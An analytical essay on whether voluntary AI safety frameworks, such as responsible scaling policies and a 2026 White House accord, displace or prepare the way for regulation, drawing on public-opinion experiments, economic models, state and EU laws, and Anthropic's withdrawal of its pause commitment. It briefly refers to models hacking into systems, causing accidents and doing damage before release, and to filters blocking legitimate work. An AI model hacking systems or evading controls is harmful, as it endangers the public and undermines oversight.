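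Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, tested the same idea with real corporate campaigns and real bills. ("ESG" refers to companies' environmental, social and governance efforts.) They ran two preregistered experiments, with the analysis fixed before they saw the data, on more than 2,800 participants chosen to resemble the US population. In the first, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste before giving their views on a bottle bill, which would charge customers a deposit and refund it when they return the bottle. Reading about the pledges did not significantly change their support for the bill. It improved their opinion of Coca-Cola's morals and credibility, but it did not make the company better at persuading them for or against the bill.

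For their second experiment, Kim and colleagues chose conditions that should have made opinion easiest to move. They picked neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, because few people have firm views about them and Malhotra and colleagues had found the most displacement on that subject. Participants read about Walmart's efforts to limit the chemicals and about Friends of the Earth, a campaign group, praising those efforts. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100 when the researchers compared different people, and by about 5 when they compared the same people before and after.

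Kim and colleagues found signs of two opposing effects. People who had read about Walmart's efforts thought the company was less likely to oppose regulation, which was associated with more support for regulation. But they also thought that someone was already fixing the problem, which was associated with less support. If AI pledges work the same way, a company that signs one and then lobbies openly against a bill would weaken the first effect but not the second.

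They also repeated the earlier test of an industry-wide program. They found no effect in the full sample and a drop of less than 2 points among participants who passed a check on whether they had taken in the information. This drop was far smaller than those among Audubon members and petition signers. Some of the difference may be because the participants were ordinary Americans rather than activists, but that doesn't explain why Malhotra and colleagues found displacement among voters too.

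Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that corporate action can raise support for legislation. In two studies of practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, they considered whether a company's change of practice might persuade people that the private sector has the problem under control or alert them to a problem that needs a law. Their results supported the second hypothesis, though the effect depended on people's politics. Kim and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, describe this kind of increase as moderate and strongest among conservatives.

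The studies may disagree partly because they asked about different kinds of law. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require the practice a company had just adopted, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went well beyond what the companies had promised. A voluntary norm could plausibly help the first kind and hurt the second. If a large egg producer can manage without cages, legislators have less reason to fear that a cage ban would ruin farmers, but fewer people may listen to a campaigner who wants them to stop eating eggs. No experiment has compared the two kinds of law directly, and the studies also differ in other ways.

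None of these studies is about AI, and public opinion is only one influence on a vote. Kim and colleagues note that their experiments provide little evidence on whether a good reputation helps companies lobby regulators directly, or whether it persuades campaigners to target companies instead of governments. The second possibility is close to Habryka's complaint about the AI safety movement. Displacement could be small among voters and still matter a great deal if it affects the few hundred people who would otherwise have organized a campaign for a law.

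### Why displacing a law can leave people better off

When a company adopts a norm purely to stop a law, and succeeds, the public doesn't necessarily lose, as John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett showed in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, citizens who want a law must first spend resources to organize. If they do, they and the companies lobby the government over how strict the law will be. The companies move first, and they can restrain themselves just enough that a campaign is no longer worthwhile for the citizens.

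Using the earlier numbers, suppose that the law has a 30 percent chance of passing if citizens campaign and no chance if they don't, and that campaigning is as bad for them as 11 percent of the harm. Without a norm, they expect to gain 12 points from the law, so they campaign and come out 1 point ahead on average. With the norm in place, the law would add only 35 points, so the expected gain drops to 10.5 and they don't campaign. The norm has prevented the law, but the citizens are 5 points ahead instead of 1.

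If the campaign sets the citizens back only 4 points, a norm this weak cannot stop it, because their expected gain of 10.5 points is still much larger. To prevent the campaign, the companies would have to remove about 27 percent of the harm themselves. The citizens would then be far better off than if they had campaigned, which would have left them 8 points ahead. The companies may gain too, since they avoid both the stricter law and having to fight it.

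The argument depends on citizens knowing what the norm achieves. Suppose citizens lose 4 points by running the campaign, and the norm removes 5 percent of the harm but they believe it removes 30 percent. They think a law would add only 10 points and expect the campaign to gain them only 3, so they drop it. They end up 5 points ahead instead of 8. Safety-washing does its damage this way, by making a weak norm look strong, which can stop a good campaign. A norm that everyone recognizes as weak will stop only a campaign that was barely worthwhile.

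Two of the model's other assumptions fit AI poorly. The first is that companies cannot take back their restraint once campaigners have given up, whereas an AI company can rewrite its framework. The second is that the people who would campaign are also the ones who would be harmed. A disaster caused by an American AI system could hurt people in other countries who have no say in American law, and a bargain that satisfies American voters may be a poor one for those people.

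Maxwell and his colleagues also found that releases of toxic chemicals fell faster in US states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which they took as a sign that companies faced a greater threat of regulation. If companies restrain themselves because they fear a law, the strength of a voluntary norm depends on how likely the law is to pass. So if campaigners abandon a bill in exchange for a pledge, companies may put less effort into the pledge.

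Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad studied the timing of regulation in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), which includes activists and boycotts. In their model, the possibility of self-regulation saves the administrative cost of public rules but also leads to delays. Who benefits depends on whether a regulator is ready to act. If no regulator is, companies restrain themselves to prevent or end a boycott, which helps activists and hurts companies. When a regulator is active, companies do so to forestall it, which works in their favor. A pledge would then clearly benefit campaigners in Washington, where no regulator is about to act, but would be riskier for them in Brussels or Sacramento.

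Some companies want a law. Dana and Nadler cite work by the economist Vincenzo Denicolò on firms that adopt costly standards to trigger tougher regulation, which raises their rivals' costs. They also cite Lyon and Maxwell's finding that regulators may demand more from a firm that has shown it can do more. An AI company that already pays for thorough testing would lose little, and might gain, from a law that made everyone test. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it passed, which is consistent with both this motive and a sincere wish for regulation.

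### Christiano's prediction

Paul Christiano, who founded the research organization from which METR grew, considered this question for AI soon after Anthropic published its first RSP in 2023. He had helped develop the idea of such frameworks and was promoting it. He did not think they could replace regulation, because some companies would never adopt them, nobody would supervise them properly, and the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer. But he believed they made effective regulation more likely, and wrote that he would have had significant reservations if he had thought they made it less likely.

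He expected legislators to learn from frameworks what companies could already do, which could both shape a rule and justify it. Frameworks would also help establish the idea that serious precautions might be necessary. Companies and testers would gain experience with procedures that many kinds of regulation would need. A published policy would also give outsiders something specific to criticize, and he hoped critics would use its gaps to argue for stricter law.

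Christiano thought that in the discussions where he had recommended frameworks, the most likely alternative was less action. In the terms of the invented example, he believed that the law's initial chance was low and that the norm would raise it. He admitted that he was no policy expert and was relying partly on the impressions of people who were. He also thought that a competent government that shared his view of the risk would regulate immediately. Even very good frameworks, in his view, would leave a lot of danger, because they might cut the risk to a tenth of its original level, which would still be far too high if the risk was large to begin with.

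One critic agreed that frameworks might become law but saw this as a danger. Like Campos, he thought companies had ignored better risk management methods from other industries. He argued that if governments enforced the companies' version, they would create an impression of safety and distract people from harms AI was already causing. He called this regulatory capture, in which an industry writes the rules that are supposed to restrain it.

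The two predictions are compatible, because frameworks could make a law both more likely and weaker. Suppose that a law based on frameworks would remove 20 percent of the harm instead of 40. The expected reduction with the norm is then 5 + 15q, so the norm would have to raise the chance of a law from 30 percent to about 47 percent to match the reduction of 12 expected without it.

### What the laws took from the frameworks

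Since 2023, lawmakers in California and New York and experts working for the European Union have written rules that resemble company frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a detailed but voluntary way to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. A company may refuse to sign it and show compliance by other means, as Meta chose to do.

| | Taken from company frameworks | Added | Left to the company |
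|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** (2025) | A published framework with risk thresholds, protections and security for model weights | A duty to follow it, reports of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers, public reasons for changes | Where to set the thresholds, and whether to hold back a dangerous model |
| **New York's RAISE Act**, as amended | Much the same framework | Faster incident reports and a state office to oversee developers | Much the same choices |
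| **EU Code of Practice**, safety chapter (2025) | A framework that sorts models into risk tiers, mostly by capability | Review by the EU's AI Office, outside evaluators in many cases, no going ahead with a model whose risk is unacceptable | The first judgment of what risk is acceptable |

California provides the best evidence that frameworks prepared the way for a law. In the opening findings of SB 53, the legislature noted that major developers had already voluntarily made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. This is very close to Christiano's first point. Companies had shown that they could write these documents, so they could hardly argue that a requirement to write them was impossible to meet.

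SB 53 also corrects a weakness that xAI and Google DeepMind exposed when they revised their voluntary frameworks in 2025. It requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Legislators probably needed some experience with voluntary frameworks to know that unexplained revisions would be a problem.

But California had tried to go further a year earlier. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing a catastrophe. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, which he signed a year later, contains neither provision.

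New York followed a similar path in a single bill. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. Both states enacted rules that resembled what companies already did, but not rules that would have overridden a company's own judgment.

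One would expect this pattern if norms help laws that copy them and hurt laws that go further. One would also expect it if frameworks had no effect, since companies fight strict rules harder than mild ones with or without a pledge. Newsom's explanation for his veto gives little support to the idea that voluntary norms displace laws. He objected that SB 1047 singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, and he did not argue that companies were already managing the risks.

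There is clearer evidence that a company tried to substitute voluntary agreements for a state law. In August 2025, OpenAI urged Governor Newsom to treat developers as meeting California's requirements if they had signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 became law the next month without such a general exemption. Companies do consider using voluntary agreements to displace law, but this strategy can fail even where the industry is large and well connected.

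In the EU, by contrast, negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, before most companies had a voluntary framework. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but it doesn't specify exactly how. The Act's code of practice filled that gap with thresholds, tests and safety reports, much of which companies had already tried. Voluntary frameworks therefore did little to bring about the law, but they helped make its requirements more specific.

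The European version is also the strictest. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter promises to go ahead with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. This promise resembles the pause commitments that companies had been weakening. The developer judges the risk first but must explain its reasoning to the AI Office, which can disagree. Europe could demand more because legislators had already created the duty and the regulator, so the companies were negotiating the details of a law they could not avoid.

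On this evidence, Christiano was largely right that frameworks would help to produce regulation, and his critic was largely right about what that regulation would contain. This may be a bad result if SB 1047 was close to becoming law, but if the realistic alternative was nothing, a statute that requires companies to keep their own promises is a clear gain. A later legislature could also add audits or minimum standards to it.

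### The White House Accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the hardest case for the view that voluntary norms lead to law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that concern about the safety of AI models and calls for regulation were growing. The government responded by endorsing what the president called corporate "self-policing". President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page text on September 29.

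The companies agreed to four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should also stop models from hacking into systems.
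- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The outside audits fill a gap in the 2023 commitments, and the clause on hacking is a direct response to the year's accidents. If a company followed all four layers conscientiously, someone outside the engineering teams would know about a problem and someone on the board would be responsible for it. Most companies' frameworks were weak on such responsibilities in 2025, so this could be a significant improvement for some signatories.

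The auditor assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a company designs a filter to catch 60 percent of requests for help with a chemical weapon. An auditor who finds that it catches 60 percent can report that it works as intended, although 40 percent of the requests get through. The chemical industry's audits under Responsible Care had a similar flaw. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Each company can choose its own auditor and tests, so two clean reports may mean different things.

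The accord also has no thresholds. A company must ensure that the problems its auditor finds are fixed, but it does not promise to delay a release until then, so on this point the accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments. Reports under the accord go to the board, whereas the 2023 commitments included public reporting.

Critics have focused on the words "believe" and "should", but the statement ends more firmly. The signatories say the controls and audits are critical whether or not the law requires them, and add that each of their companies is "committed to doing this". A lawyer could make use of that sentence, but the controls and audits it refers to are vaguely defined, so a company could claim to have kept its promise by hiring a friendly auditor for a week.

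The 2026 text differs most clearly from the 2023 one in how it treats legislation. In 2023 a law was the expected next stage, but the 2026 signatories say only that as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and nobody has promised to pursue this.

The accord also resembles the kind of program that most reduced support for regulation in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, because it can be presented as covering an entire industry. At least one signatory presented it that way. According to The Western Journal, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote on X the next day that the leaders of "every major American lab" had committed themselves, and that this should give people more confidence that the technology would work as intended. People who believe him have less reason to ask for a law. Kim and colleagues found much smaller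 effects, which suggests that few voters will change their minds. The officials and campaigners who follow AI closely matter more, and many of them scorned the accord.

Whether the accord did any damage depends on what Congress would have done without it. If a federal law had a 5 percent chance, its expected value in the invented example was only 2 points, and a norm that removed 5 percent of the harm would be worth having even if it ruled out a law. If the summer's accidents had raised the chance to 50 percent, the expected value was 20 points, and the same norm would do net harm if it lowered the chance by more than about 7 percentage points. Public alarm tends to fade after an accident, so a pledge that lets legislators delay for a few months until it does could do far more damage than one signed in a quiet year.

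A voluntary norm could also displace a stronger voluntary norm, a loss that the usual comparison between norms and laws leaves out. Crowell & Moring describes the accord as a move in the opposite direction from the government vetting that the president ordered in June. Both schemes are voluntary, but a government examiner does not depend on the company for fees, and the examiner's findings would reach officials who could act on them. If companies now treat an auditor they choose themselves as enough, the accord will have displaced the stronger scheme, whatever its effect on legislation.

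The signing did not stop the state lawsuits against OpenAI or the Federal Trade Commission's investigation. These cases rely on laws that existed before the accord, so they don't show whether new ones will pass. But they suggest that the accord did not reassure state prosecutors. The three most important laws on frontier AI came from US states and the European Union, where the president's signature has the least influence.

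The next federal step falls to the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that the president announced on October 4 to coordinate AI policy. Crowell & Moring report that it will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, and produce a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. A separate executive order gave officials 60 days to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence", according to Business Standard. Any later statute would need to define what it covers.

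The report could recommend turning the four layers into law, which would support the defenders' view. But a statute that copied the layers word for word would still let each company decide what its controls were for. To improve on the accord, legislators would have to add what the companies left out, such as a common standard for auditors and a rule that developers must fix the problems auditors find before releasing a model. If the report instead cites the accord as a reason to leave the industry alone, the accord will be the clearest example so far of a voluntary norm displacing a law on AI.

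## What happens when a voluntary norm is withdrawn or discredited

If a voluntary norm takes the place of a law, the public can end up with neither, because the company that adopted the norm can drop it. The best-documented case in AI is Anthropic's revision of its RSP in February 2026. Anthropic openly withdrew its pause commitment and gave its reasons, and some of its staff then argued with critics in public.

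### What Anthropic removed

In the first RSP, Anthropic committed to stop scaling up its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures that their abilities required. GovAI quotes a later summary of the policy, in which the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". The commitment did not depend on what other companies did, except through an escape clause.

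In 2023 that clause covered only an extreme emergency. Anthropic broadened it in the policy's second version, allowing itself to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) shows that the company had loosened other parts too. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. On May 14, 2025, days before activating the ASL-3 protections, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic said that the few employees capable of such a theft made little difference to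 the risks ASL-3 was meant to address. That may be right, but the company will struggle to convince outsiders that the timing was a coincidence.

In version 3.0, Anthropic removed the pause commitment. GovAI lists several other changes. At higher levels, the old policy would have required security strong enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model. The new version instead recommends this security for the whole industry. Anthropic also dropped a threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, along with a promise to show, once a model reached it, that the company had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It kept its existing protections, including those against biological misuse.

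### What Anthropic added

The gap between what Anthropic now plans to do by itself and what it recommends for the whole industry is largest for models that could dramatically speed up research. It recommends that a developer of such a model make a strong argument that nobody could use it to cause a catastrophe, including a hostile state or the developer's own chief executive. Anthropic itself mostly commits to making an effort at that stage, rather than to achieving that result. It plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep records of all critical development work and search them for problems, examine how its models behave, and publish what it finds.

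The most substantial addition is the Risk Report, which Anthropic promises to publish every three to six months. In each report, the company must estimate the overall risk from its models and explain why the benefits justify it. The report must cover all public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. Including internal models matters because a model can do damage before its release, as the accidents of summer 2026 showed. If Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because rivals are creating similar risks, it must describe how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, must then approve the report.

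Outside experts must review a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and omits information readers need to judge the risk. In version 3.0, a model counted as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their criticisms. These conditions are stricter than the White House Accord's requirements for auditors, but Anthropic decides when a model has reached the threshold. When it announced the policy, Anthropic (2026) said that none of its models had reached it, though it was already running trial reviews.

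The new policy also makes commitments that depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it cannot yet make that argument but has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can. If one rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

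The second of these commitments is hard to trigger because it requires strong evidence of safety from every relevant competitor. If Anthropic has four such competitors, and each is independently 80 percent likely to provide that evidence, the chance that all four do is only 41 percent (0.8⁴). One secretive rival is enough to keep the commitment from ever applying.

GovAI points out a change in the starting point that may have larger effects. Anthropic used to start from strict requirements and could relax them if rivals were careless. Now it starts from weaker requirements and will tighten them if rivals are careful. Suppose two companies would both prefer that both be careful. If both follow the old rule, they start out strict, and neither gives the other a reason to relax. If both follow the new one, they start out lax and stay that way because each is waiting for the other to tighten first,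 even though they are just as willing to match each other as before. The commitment to be careful when in the lead could break this deadlock, but only if one company is clearly ahead and admits it.

Five weeks after publishing version 3.0, Anthropic added in version 3.1 that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases its commitments did not cover. It described the changes in that version as mostly clarifications. Anthropic was telling readers that it had not ruled out a pause, but no outsider could show that the company had breached this statement.

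### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky defended version 3.0 in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post he published the day the policy was released. He thought the old policy had done some things really well but also had harmful effects that few people understood, and that these harms would grow as models became more capable. He did not believe either version could keep the risks low on a voluntary basis.

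Much of his argument was about which goals motivate people. He credited the RSP with getting many departments to cooperate on protecting models against misuse for biological weapons, a goal that was difficult but achievable. The security goals for the next levels were not achievable without something like a pause, and he thought such goals distort a company's priorities and discourage it from declaring that a model has crossed a threshold.

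This is a good argument about goals, but the old requirements were also limits. If a bridge can carry only 10 tons, a 10-ton limit is still correct even if nobody can strengthen the bridge this year. Karnofsky answered that a limit on one company does little to protect the world, because others would continue and Anthropic would lose its influence over how the technology developed.

Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would alert others to the danger. The founders of the RSP idea had imagined that a company would stop at a clear line and the world would see why. But Anthropic's evidence on biological risk was still ambiguous. Karnofsky expected that if the company paused on such evidence, it would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He compared the situation to a race in which the leader is the most credible person to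 offer a draw.

He rejected the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the industry because he thought some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, the problem is worse than a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies would prefer joint restraint to a race. A company that would rather race for the lead than join in restraint has no reason to promise restraint in return for a rival's.

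Karnofsky thought pausing could be right in some future circumstances and had written a private document about them, but he had little confidence that anyone could define those circumstances well enough to commit to pausing in advance. This leaves the decision to Anthropic's leaders, who have billions of dollars at stake. His financial and family ties to the company are another reason for caution, though several people without such ties accepted much of his reasoning.

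Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who reviewed Anthropic's policy for GovAI, reacted badly at first, mainly because losing the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the details. As they saw it, Anthropic could have kept the commitment and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. Using the escape clause would have rewarded the company for arguing that it was adding little risk, even when it wasn't. They preferred the open withdrawal, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

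They still thought Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. Neither would have required it to stop while others continued. They also thought that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation, since that is the obvious solution. In their view, whether the revision did more good than harm would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how other companies responded.

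### The people who had relied on the promise

Mowshowitz preferred an open withdrawal to a silent breach, and especially to a rewrite just before a release. But he argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that breaking a promise does harm even when there is a good reason for it. Part of that harm falls on others, because companies and governments will find it harder to trust any AI company's word the next time they try to coordinate.

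Almost nobody in the debate said that Anthropic should pause simply because it had promised to. Even Habryka called the old RSP unworkable and thought the company was right to abandon it, but he wanted Anthropic held accountable for publishing it. A commenter on Karnofsky's post said this mattered because many people had relied on the promise and made career decisions based on it.

Karnofsky had seen few specific examples of this. The best evidence came from an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, claimed that Anthropic and its staff had presented the commitments as firmer than they were in order to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation. He thought it plausible that they had also used the commitments to attract investors.

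Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agreed with part of this. He expected that some staff had used the RSP to dismiss critics, and said it had definitely played some role in recruitment. He would not comment on fundraising. He disagreed about regulation because he thought the original aim had been to make conditional promises more likely to become law. He thought the 2023 text and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He said this reflected poor judgment and that he was among those who had acted poorly.

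Thomas's admission is persuasive because he was criticizing himself and his employer while defending the new policy. It doesn't show how many people changed jobs, gave money or held back criticism because of the pause commitment. Someone could find out by asking people who joined Anthropic in 2023 and 2024 what they thought the promise was, and ideally checking their answers against messages from the time.

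A withdrawn norm differs from one that never existed because people have relied on it. Suppose a researcher turned down a job at a regulator in 2023 because she believed Anthropic would stop if its models became too dangerous. When the company changes its policy, she cannot get those years back, and the regulator has gone without her work. Had Anthropic promised nothing, she might have chosen differently. Announcing the change honestly limits further harm, and announcing it earlier would have limited it more. Thomas said that staff had been discussing something like version 3.0 since January 2025, more than a year before the public heard about it.

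### Whose predictions from 2023 held up

The withdrawal also led some people to revisit their predictions. Evan Hubinger had thought there was a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would eventually force it to pause, and Habryka set up a prediction market on the question. According to Mowshowitz, the market's probability was about zero by April 2026.

Hubinger came to agree that people should put less weight on the original case for RSPs. He said it had always depended on governments turning the promises into regulation, which he by then considered extremely unlikely. Another participant told a critic that the critic's view of RSPs had held up better than the participant's own, but disagreed with many of the conclusions the critic drew from it. Karnofsky wished the first RSP had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. He also thought early descriptions of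 the idea, which he had helped develop, had been too optimistic about how much tests would reveal.

Habryka made a smaller concession about his own forecasts. He had thought AI progress should halt when models reached roughly the abilities he now expected by early 2027. Two years earlier, he would have guessed that those abilities were more than three years away. He said the world was nowhere near ready to coordinate a global pause by early 2027. He had never expected much political support for slowing AI down, and he thought that support had turned out about as well as he predicted, or slightly better.

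Critics were therefore right that the pause commitment would not hold under competition. Their own preferred strategy had not produced a pause either, but most of the effort went elsewhere, so that failure is weak evidence of what the strategy could have achieved. Hubinger's pessimism about regulation was only partly justified, because lawmakers did turn frameworks into statutes, though the American statutes left out the duty to stop.

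Mowshowitz made a new, testable prediction, promising to say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The pauses of summer 2026 probably don't meet his condition, since Anthropic stopped only some of its work, and only for weeks.

### How competitors changed their frameworks

GovAI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything like Risk Reports. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that by July 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also retreated from their pause promises.

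xAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all loosened parts of their frameworks in 2025, before Anthropic's version 3.0, so Anthropic can't be blamed for all of this. The same pressures could have led every company to loosen its framework, even without an example to follow. Some changes also went the other way, such as the fuller frameworks that companies published as legal deadlines approached.

OpenAI's April 2025 clause is worth comparing with Anthropic's because each company had to decide how a rival's carelessness should affect its own duties.

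| | What triggers the clause | What the company may or must do | What it must tell the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, before version 3.0** | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own safeguards | That AI poses a serious risk, its own models included |
| **OpenAI, April 2025** | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its requirements if this adds no meaningful risk, but must stay more protective than the rival | That it has made an adjustment |
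| **Anthropic, version 3.0** | All relevant rivals can show strong safety, or Anthropic has a clear lead | Must delay until its own case for safety is strong enough | How rivals affected its decision, if it relies on them to justify a risk |

OpenAI's trigger is the easiest for outsiders to check because a model release is public, whereas they can't easily tell whether a company is "about to" pass a threshold. OpenAI's clause also sets a floor by requiring the company to stay more protective than its rival. But that floor is low if the rival releases a model with almost no protections, and each company that uses the clause lowers the floor for the next.

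Suppose a careless company's safeguards stop 20 percent of misuse, and OpenAI lowers its own from 90 percent to 60. A third company with the same clause could then lower its safeguards to just above 60 percent. OpenAI's requirement that an adjustment add no meaningful risk is supposed to prevent this, but every company can argue that its own reduction adds little risk once the others have made theirs. The same argument worried GovAI in Anthropic's case.

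### What else could fill the gap

Law is the obvious replacement for a withdrawn promise, but the laws in California and New York are weak because they mostly hold a company to a framework it can rewrite. Anthropic meets such requirements through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. As a result, it can revise the RSP without automatically changing its legal duties, but the most ambitious promises may never become enforceable.

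The gap is smaller in Europe because Anthropic signed the EU's Code of Practice, under which a developer goes ahead with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. One reader asked Karnofsky how the Code differed from the regulation he said did not exist. The question was fair, because Anthropic dropped a promise from its own policy while remaining bound by a similar one in Europe. However, a company could still call a risk acceptable because its rivals impose the same risk, so the Code's effect depends largely on whether European officials accept that reasoning.

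Contracts could fill part of the gap, because a customer can sue over a broken contract. A bank that uses AI agents might require the developer to maintain certain controls and report any failure. Anthropic must already ensure that partners offering its models on their own platforms run the same filters against biological misuse, and its policy makes one official responsible for checking that major contracts are consistent with the RSP.

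But customers mostly pay to protect themselves. The bank wants an agent that stays within its instructions, and gains almost nothing from a filter that makes a distant terrorist attack less likely. The filter may hurt the bank, since filters sometimes block legitimate work. Karnofsky mentions customers who complained or asked for exemptions. Private contracts are therefore more likely to replace promises about controlling agents than promises about catastrophic misuse.

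A government has more reason to care about harm to the public, and it is a large enough customer to set conditions. But it can also use its buying power to demand fewer restrictions. In early 2026 Anthropic clashed with the US Department of War over limits on military use of its models. Mowshowitz credited the company for standing by its position, and had more hope for stands that companies take now than for promises about what they will do later.

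### Two experiments on broken and missing norms

Withdrawing a rule does not always return people to how they behaved before it, as Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), a study of ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m. After counting late arrivals for four weeks, the researchers had six centers introduce a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. The other four centers changed nothing.

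The number of parents coming late rose to about twice its earlier level at the centers with the fine. They dropped the fine after 12 weeks, but lateness stayed at the higher level for the remaining four weeks of the study. Lateness didn't change much at the other four centers.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine led them to see lateness as a service they could buy, and they may have kept seeing it that way after the fine was removed. Or parents may not have known how a center would react to repeated lateness, and learned from the fine that the worst consequence was 10 shekels.

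The second explanation applies to AI companies more easily than the first. Before 2026, nobody knew what a leading developer would lose by dropping its central safety promise. Anthropic received several weeks of criticism, then raised money at a much higher valuation. Its rivals could conclude that the penalty for withdrawal, called k in the earlier game, is small, and they would remember this even if Anthropic restored its old wording.

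The comparison has limits. The researchers removed a penalty that day-care centers had imposed on parents, whereas Anthropic withdrew its own promise. Parents made low-stakes decisions alone and could not negotiate with one another, while a company's decisions involve its staff and board. The study covered only ten centers and followed them for four weeks after the fine ended. Anthropic's partial pauses in summer 2026 suggest that a sense of obligation, or at least of danger, can outlast a written rule.

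In *Do the Right Thing* (2009), Cristina Bicchieri and Erte Xiao studied how people respond to what others do and to what others think is right. They used the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money with a stranger who has no say. Before choosing, some dividers learned what most others had done in an earlier session, what most others thought people should do, or both. Sometimes the two messages conflicted, so a divider might learn that others approved of sharing equally but had mostly kept the money.

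When the messages conflicted, people's expectations of what others would do predicted how much they gave, but their beliefs about what others approved of had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for those expectations.

In version 3.0 of the RSP, Anthropic gives its rivals a similar pair of messages. Its industry-wide recommendations set out what it thinks developers should do, and its own plan sets out what it will do. If companies behave like the people in the experiment, they will copy the plan and ignore the recommendations. The finding also gives some support to Karnofsky's hope that rivals will compete to match the quality of Anthropic's Risk Reports, since those are visible conduct too.

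Participants in the dictator game lost nothing if others behaved differently, so they had no competitive reason to copy one another. AI companies do have such a reason, which could make their rivals' conduct even more influential. On the other hand, the participants made a quick decision about a small sum, and no regulator or journalist was going to ask them about it afterwards. The experiment makes it plausible that stated ideals have little influence when practice contradicts them, but it doesn't measure how much weight a company's board gives to either.

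### Do critics help to empty a norm?

Defenders say that critics who call every framework worthless remove the reward for adopting one, which can leave a norm with little force before any company withdraws it. In 2023, Paul Christiano welcomed criticism of specific weaknesses but wanted people to remember that having an RSP was significantly better than not having one. In 2026, Thomas expected plenty of anger about the broken promise and very little discussion of whether the new policy was good. He similarly asked critics to attack the new policy's vague goals and test its methods.

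Even fair criticism can discourage promises if it falls only on the companies that make them. Suppose a company loses 2 points by running a strong framework and gains 3 in goodwill, but has an even chance of later having to withdraw the framework and losing 3 more. On average it ends up half a point worse off (3 − 2 − 1.5), so it does better by promising nothing. The penalty that keeps companies to their promises therefore also gives other companies a reason not to make any. If critics took a point away from companies with no framework, adopting one would be the better choice.

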